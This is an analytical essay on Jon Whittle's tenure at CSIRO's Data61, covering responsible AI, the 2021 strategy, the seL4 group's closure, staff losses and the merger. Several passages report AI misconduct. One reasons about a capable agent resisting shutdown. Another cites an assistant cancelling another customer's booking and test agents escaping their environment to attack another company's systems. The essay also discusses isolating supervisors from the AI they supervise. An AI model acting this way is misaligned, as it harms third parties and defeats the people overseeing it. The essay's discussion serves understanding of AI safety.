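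Later in 2023, Whittle gave his fullest definition of responsible AI in *What is responsible AI anyway?*, an essay for the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE). He wrote that responsible AI is the practice of developing and using AI so that it benefits individuals, groups and society while minimising the risk of negative consequences, a definition he took from the book. He added that responsibility lies on a spectrum. He saw ChatGPT's guardrails against bias as evidence of a responsible approach, although the chatbot still showed some bias.

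In the same essay, Whittle tells organisations to ask whether their definition of responsible AI is "specific enough to be falsifiable". His own definition isn't, because almost any company can say it has minimised risk. A team can test it only after specifying which benefits it expects, which harms it will look for and how much harm is too much. The interviews suggest that teams often skip this step, at least for wellbeing.

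Whittle divides the risks of AI into those from using it, those from the way people develop it, and broader risks to society. His examples of the last are the environmental impact of running ChatGPT, the mining of minerals for data centres and phones, and the low-paid workers in Africa who labelled violent and racist text so that ChatGPT could avoid producing it. He calls these broader risks arguably more important than the others, and the hardest to manage. The engineering research also helps least with them, since a switch or a black box does not change the wages of people who label data. Whittle recommends consulting lawyers, social scientists and anthropologists.

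In *Jon Whittle versus AI*, an undated profile by The Brilliant from his Data61 years, Whittle said that about 80% of AI practitioners were men and that designers tend to design for themselves, even subconsciously. He gave the example of a CV-sorting system that marked down people who had taken time off to care for children, because its makers had treated uninterrupted employment as desirable. He also said that women made up 55% of Data61's latest recruits.

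Parents on the team might well have noticed the problem with the CVs, but a routine check of how the system scored men and women could also have found it, whoever was on the team. The catalogue's claim that a diverse team "can effectively eliminate bias" is stronger than Whittle's. The known uses it lists are diversity programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the existence of these programmes doesn't show that they reduce bias. The CSIRO interviewees mostly traced bias to data, and one of them said that "you can only tweak the data that you have". A diverse team may be quicker to see that a group is missing from the data, but it would still have to pay to collect more.

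### Advice to business in 2025 and 2026

Since leaving Data61, Whittle has spoken mainly to managers. CSIRO Publishing (2026) released his second book, *AI for Business*, in January 2026. In a review of the same title for the trade magazine Books+Publishing, Lomas quotes the book's line that "AI is not magic. It's just maths" and praises its attention to ethics, environmental impact and cybersecurity. On Melbourne Business School's podcast *In Business with AI* in 2026, Whittle called himself an "AI positivist", someone who believes that AI is ultimately a force for good but has serious risks to manage.

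He also said on the podcast that there was now "too much guidance" on responsible AI, since every consultant, large company and business school had produced some. In 2023 he had complained that the guidance was too general. Both complaints can be right, and his colleagues have added 63 patterns to the guidance. He advises companies to distil what they find, but nobody has tested which patterns work, so companies have little basis for doing so.

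Whittle said companies cannot have a person check every decision an AI makes, so they should let it make about 80% of decisions alone and send the riskier 20% to a human. He took the figures from research at Stanford. The Leadership Institute's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a report of a keynote he gave at an AI summit, describes this research as a study of 51 successful deployments.

Checking the riskiest decisions is sensible, and it matches the mode switcher, in which an expert reviews decisions in critical situations. The numbers are much less reliable. A study of successes cannot show that the 80/20 split caused them, because companies that failed may have used it too. A deployment can also succeed commercially while harming people nobody consulted. The right share must depend on the work, because a company that recommends films can leave more to the AI than a hospital can. The method also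 requires someone to sort decisions by risk and keep the sorting up to date, but the CSIRO interviews found that teams tended to assess risk only once.

In the keynote, Whittle told leaders that the barriers to using AI well are human rather than technical. He was talking about getting value from AI, not about building values into software. Still, his emphasis differs from 2019, when he argued that engineers lacked methods, and is closer to his Monash group's finding about organisational culture.

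### Risks from highly capable AI

Whittle has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He told The Brilliant that there was "absolutely no evidence" of an existential threat in the near future, though he would not connect today's AI to the nuclear codes. On the podcast We Not Me (2026), recorded in December 2025, he said of the idea of robots taking over, "I don't believe that for a second." He was worried about other changes, such as what AI will do to human connection and psychology. He also repeated that AI companies were in an arms race, partly over who could make the most money, but accepted that their leaders probably want to serve humanity.

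The research at Data61 supports neither this confidence nor the opposite view. The people interviewed in 2021 were building things like crop forecasts, medical risk scores and drones, and nobody asked them about systems more capable than their own. ATSE's essay also supports neither view, since none of Whittle's three kinds of risk includes people losing control of an AI system.

On the Melbourne Business School podcast, Whittle described AI as "just large-scale statistical pattern matching". This is a reason not to treat a chatbot as a person, but one can infer little from it about what such a system might be able to do. Whittle himself gave a counterexample when he recalled that for years people assumed a machine good at finding patterns in data could not be creative, until generative AI "busted" that myth.

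Of Whittle's research, *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (2024), which he co-wrote, comes closest to the question of human control over AI. It offers 16 patterns for agents that take a general goal from a user and work out the steps themselves. People who fear losing control of AI worry that a capable agent of this kind might resist being turned off, because it could not then reach its goal. A mode switcher, which lets the user turn off an AI component, would be of little use against such an agent because it relies on the component to comply.

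## What Data61 funded and cut under Whittle

As director, Whittle also helped decide which research Data61 funded. In May 2021, ten months after he arrived, he announced a five-year strategy that concentrated on AI and ended several other lines of research. From 2024 CSIRO was short of money, and Data61 lost staff until CSIRO merged it with another unit.

### The 2021 strategy

CSIRO (2021) gave the strategy three goals: to develop AI and spread its use in Australia, to use digital technology for the country's "recovery and resilience", and to change how scientists work by giving them digital tools. It expected to create about 100 positions, including 30 for postdoctoral researchers. In the short term, the changes could affect up to 70 people.

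The Canberra Times reported that Whittle told staff about the cuts on 17 May. Managers expected 57 redundancies. They were also considering ending eight contracts early and might let four more run out, for a possible total of 69 job losses. The areas they cut included biological data science, robotics, wireless systems and legal informatics. In an email, Whittle said he hoped to find some of the affected staff other work at CSIRO. He expected the headcount, then more than 450, to recover within two years.

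A stable headcount would not have helped everyone who lost a position. Larry Marshall, then CSIRO's chief executive, told senators in June 2021 that some people might be unable to retrain for the new areas (Sadler, *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*). The staff union objected that CSIRO's executives had only recently praised Data61's importance to the government's digital plans.

None of the three goals mentions ethics or human values. Most of the new AI jobs were in technical fields such as machine learning and computer vision, though two of the fields CSIRO listed, software engineering for AI and collaboration between humans and AI, were close to Whittle's research. The short public statement may not cover all of Data61's work, however. Data61's researchers had finished interviewing CSIRO's engineers about the AI ethics principles in April, so the responsible AI work had begun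 before Whittle announced the strategy.

### The National AI Centre

The federal budget released a week before the cuts became public included about $124 million for an AI Action Plan. The government used part of this to set up a National AI Centre in Data61, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched*.

The centre's own budget is uncertain. iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* gives $50 million, while The Canberra Times gives $53.8 million for all of CSIRO's new AI initiatives. Brookes' *National AI Centre unveils plan to double skills, business adoption* reports that CSIRO received $44.79 million over four years for the centre and for graduate and university programmes.

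The centre's task was to connect Australian AI experts with businesses, and it did not develop technology itself. It started with three themes: AI at scale, responsible AI, and diversity and inclusion. By 2024 it aimed to double the share of Australian businesses using AI, lift the country's AI skills above the global average, and move Australia from 11th to eighth in a Stanford ranking of national AI activity. Google was the first "foundation partner". Foundation partners paid $250,000 a year and helped create the centre's frameworks and guidance. Their involvement could give the centre practical knowledge, but it also gave companies that sell AI some influence over advice on using it responsibly.

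Whittle spoke publicly for the centre, saying at its launch that it would help Australia in "leading the world in ethical AI", according to ProcessOnline's *Aus Govt launches National Artificial Intelligence Centre*. When he left CSIRO, two executives told staff in an email that he had "led the creation" of the centre, Information Age reported. The email may have overstated his role. Whittle ran the unit that set up the centre, but the government decided to have one, paid for it and chose where to put it.

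iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reports that the government's 2024 budget provided $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" National AI Centre and an advisory board, both in the industry department. The centre left CSIRO on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. Data61 therefore lost its main official role in coordinating Australian AI while Whittle was still director.

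### The dispute over seL4

The best-documented cut of 2021 was the closure of Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Because an error there can expose everything that runs on top of it, the group used formal verification. They wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and produced a computer-checked proof that the code follows it. seL4 was the first operating system kernel with such a proof.

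The proof lets designers rely on seL4 to keep programs apart. In a drone, for example, an attacker who broke into the camera software could not reach the flight controls if the designer had given the camera no access to them. In 2020, CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* promoted the kernel's use in defence systems and in autonomous air and ground vehicles. A year later, CSIRO told the group that it did not fit the new strategy.

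Gernot Heiser, a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) who had founded the group, replied to CSIRO's explanations in a post on his blog microkerneldude, *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021). He was a party to the dispute because the closure ended a large joint project between CSIRO and his university. He reconstructed one staff meeting from what he called "sparse notes", but he quoted other messages directly. Journalists also obtained similar explanations from CSIRO.

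| CSIRO's reason | Heiser's reply |
|---|---|
| The technology is mature and has good support outside CSIRO | seL4 is ready to use, but much research remains on the kernel and on the systems built with it |
| The group does not fit a strategy focused on AI, or on cybersecurity connected with AI | Autonomous vehicles and other AI systems need a verified base to resist attacks |
| seL4 is open source, so it is hard to build an Australian industry on it | Australian companies already base their business on it, and a defence-funded project uses it to protect critical infrastructure |
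| Data61 is leaving areas that lack critical mass, cutting-edge science or market demand | The group and its UNSW partners had about 20 full-time staff, and their recent research had won three best-paper awards |

Heiser has the better argument about whether the research was mature. His group was working on timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take, because programs that share a processor can slow each other down. Heiser compared CSIRO's view to calling combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car. But the fact that the research was unfinished does not show that CSIRO, rather than someone else, should have funded it.

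Marshall's argument was about where the benefits would go. He told senators that the technology had earlier been sold to the chipmaker Qualcomm for a one-off fee, which brought no continuing royalties even though the technology went into two billion mobile devices. He did not think a company based on seL4 was feasible in Australia. Heiser's examples show that some Australian companies and the defence department did benefit, but he gives no figures for sales or jobs. He also accuses CSIRO of contradicting itself by claiming both that there was too little demand for such research and that it had good support elsewhere, but both could be true if most of the support came from abroad. CSIRO also joined its reasons with "and/or", so it may not have meant that this group's work lacked demand.

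The argument about critical mass is less fair to the group, because if it was too small in 2021, CSIRO's own decisions had helped to make it so. According to Heiser, Trustworthy Systems had once been by far the largest group in Data61 but had only about 14 CSIRO staff left, because managers had neither replaced people who left nor renewed fixed-term contracts. In iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*, he said that more than half the team had gone in the previous 12 months. Whittle led Data61 for most of that period.

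Heiser also describes two reviews of Data61's research. In about 2017, Bob Williamson, then Data61's chief scientist, rated six groups as top-class, including Trustworthy Systems and the legal informatics team, both of which CSIRO disbanded in 2021. A later external review was more critical and included comments about living off the past, which Heiser thought referred to his group. He blamed managers for this criticism because, he said, they had told the group to present only its past impact. Both accounts come from Heiser, so they are weak evidence of how the group compared with others, but they suggest that Data61's leaders did not choose which groups to keep by scientific reputation alone.

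UNSW offered to pay the team for six months, until the end of 2021. Heiser says one industry partner cancelled a project worth millions, while the others transferred theirs to the university. Trustworthy Systems announced that it had agreed in November 2021 to work with the Swiss company Neutrality on protecting humanitarian organisations from cyberattacks. The group's survival supports CSIRO's claim that others would fund the research. However, UNSW made its offer only after CSIRO announced the closure, so CSIRO risked losing the team altogether.

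### Two meanings of "trustworthy"

A CSIRO spokesperson told InnovationAus that the agency would turn to cybersecurity and emerging areas such as "Trustworthy AI". "Trustworthy" has a different meaning here than in the old group's name.

Trustworthy Systems proved exact statements about a program, such as that it never lets one component read another's memory without permission. Trustworthy AI can be shown, with evidence, to meet the standards set for it, which may include fairness or respect for human autonomy. Such standards are harder to specify than rules about memory access. A proof about the kernel doesn't establish whether a CV-sorting program treats parents fairly, and an attacker could still replace the program after an audit found it fair.

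The two kinds of research could complement each other. For example, a kernel like seL4 could prevent an AI component from reaching the code of the catalogue's mode switcher, which is meant to turn that component off. This would remove one way for the safeguard to fail.

Heiser's claim that AI needs a verified base is therefore strong for drones and self-driving cars, where a break-in could kill someone. It is weaker for a chatbot or a CV sorter, which can do most of its harm while working as its makers intended. CSIRO could reasonably have given the second kind of problem priority, but it defended the decision on other grounds. Marshall talked about industry and national benefit, and CSIRO told the group's staff by email that Data61 would focus on "the intersection of AI and Cyber". Whittle began his career in automated theorem proving and knew this kind of research well, so unfamiliarity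 is unlikely to explain the cut.

### The losses from 2024

In October 2020 the government gave CSIRO an extra $454 million to help it through the pandemic, and this money ran out in 2023–24. In March 2024, according to the CSIRO Staff Association, Data61's leaders told staff that a shortfall could reduce its operations by up to 20%. Brookes reported in *CSIRO's Data61 braces for job losses, funding crunch* that the union feared almost 100 job losses, but that CSIRO said it had made no decisions.

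Senator David Pocock asked Marshall's successor, Doug Hilton, about this on 1 July 2024. Hilton said Data61 was considering its budget but there was "no plan as yet for those staff cuts", according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2024). He expected a plan within weeks or months.

The union later counted 120 departures since July 2024. It listed 59 resignations, 42 fixed-term contracts that were not renewed, seven retirements and ten casual staff whom CSIRO let go, which add up to two fewer than its total. The union says that CSIRO admitted the total in November 2025, hours before a Senate hearing, and released the details in 2026 after the union had started a formal dispute. But in April 2026 a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm the figure to InnovationAus. A Senate inquiry repeated the figure that month in the Parliament of Australia's *Challenges*,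 but attributed it to the union.

The breakdown also corrects an earlier claim by the union. According to *The mood is ominous at CSIRO* (2025), a press report that the CSIRO Staff Association republished, the union said that more than 100 full-time research roles on two- or three-year contracts had not been renewed or replaced. In the later figures, only 42 people left because their contracts ended, and another 34 resigned from fixed-term jobs. Some of the 34 may have resigned because they expected no renewal, but the figures don't show how many.

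Some of the 120 would have left anyway. The union says they made up about 20% of the workforce, which implies about 600 staff. In its submission to the Senate inquiry, CSIRO (2026) reports that staff change has averaged 10% a year since 2018, and that 85% of this was ordinary turnover, or 8.5% of staff a year. July 2024 to November 2025 is about 16 months, so the expected number of ordinary departures is:

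600 × 0.085 × 16/12 = 68

More than half of the 120 departures would therefore have been unremarkable if CSIRO had replaced the people who left. The union's breakdown does not include how many people joined Data61 in the same period, so it cannot show exactly how much the unit shrank. But the unit clearly shrank, since CSIRO said in September 2025 that Data61 had too many administrators for its reduced number of researchers.

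The union calls these losses "shadow cuts" and accuses managers of hiding them. Hilton's answer in 2024 could have been true when he gave it, because a unit can shrink without a redundancy plan if managers don't replace staff who leave. The effect on research may be similar to that of redundancies. The union told the Senate inquiry that the loss of Data61's researchers had ended a project on managing floods in northern Australia. Early-career researchers were the largest group to leave, with 28 departures. The union lists job titles and sites but not research fields, so it is unclear from its figures whether Whittle protected responsible AI by cutting other work.

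He had limited room to do so because CSIRO's board and executive controlled the agency's budget, and he sat on neither. In October 2025 the minister, Tim Ayres, told CSIRO that he expected both research on AI and quantum technology and lower operating costs. By then, according to the union's figures, the unit that did much of CSIRO's AI research had lost about a fifth of its staff.

### Whittle's exit and the merger

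Whittle left on 14 November 2025, the same day Marcus Zipper stepped down as head of CSIRO's manufacturing unit. CSIRO thanked both directors, and neither responded to Information Age's request for comment. Whittle's deputy, Aaron Quigley, had moved to the Australian National University in October. Liming Zhu became acting director of Data61.

Four days later, CSIRO (2025) announced that it would change its research direction and shrink its workforce because its funding was not keeping up with its costs. It expected to lose 300 to 350 research jobs. Its list of affected units included environment, health, agriculture and minerals, but not Data61 or manufacturing. According to the union, managers began talking to staff about merging those two units later that month. If the executives had already planned the merger, it would make sense that both directors left together, since a single unit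 needs only one head. But this does not establish why Whittle left.

In the merger proposal, which the union quotes, the executives argued that both units struggled to balance their own research against requests for help from the rest of CSIRO, and that a single unit could set priorities and deal with industry and government more easily. The union saw the merger as the end of the "Data61 experiment". CSIRO presented it in May 2026 as one of several "strategic science shifts". Strategy is hard to separate from savings here, because CSIRO told the Senate inquiry in its submission that the research changes of November 2025 were "not budget driven", but also that it needed the money they would save.

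### Responsible AI after Data61

According to the farewell email, Whittle had built "Australia's largest Responsible AI team", but the email didn't give the team's size. The work continued in the new Technology unit. In July 2026, CSIRO's *Solutions-led science recognised among 2026 Eureka Prize finalists* listed a project on engineering AI for diversity and inclusion among the finalists for a national science prize. Quigley's *2025 Sydney, Australia* also mentions a Responsible AI Research Centre funded by CSIRO, the South Australian government and the University of Adelaide. Both show that CSIRO still does such research, but not how many of the team are left.

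Zhu, by then a research director in the unit, wrote in CSIRO's *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026) about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In one of his examples, a user asked an AI assistant to move them up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another customer's booking. In a more serious case, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke out of the test environment and attacked another company's systems to find the answers.

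Zhu asks how much judgement developers should build into a model and how much should come from a separate system that supervises it. He is writing about AI that acts outside its users' control, a danger missing from Whittle's 2023 list of risks, though he does not predict that robots will take over. A separate supervisor must be protected from the AI it supervises, which is the isolation problem that Trustworthy Systems had worked on.

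### Whittle's influence on the priorities

The pattern catalogue draws on the Monash agile study. This and the shared authors are good evidence that Whittle's earlier research influenced how the responsible AI team worked. His 2021 call for Australia to specialise in ethical AI also matches one of the National AI Centre's first themes.

The case that he shaped Data61's wider priorities is weaker. Data61's ethics framework predated him, and Lu and Zhu led the responsible AI research. The government wanted "trusted, secure and responsible" AI under its action plan and had money to spend on it, so the centre would probably have adopted a similar theme under another director. CSIRO also did not cite human values as a reason for closing the seL4 group.

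Whittle presented the 2021 strategy to staff and was responsible for carrying it out. But a director with no interest in Schwartz's values could have chosen the same three goals, given the government's enthusiasm for AI and Marshall's support. Such a director might well have kept a responsible AI team too, though perhaps with fewer software engineers and more lawyers or philosophers.
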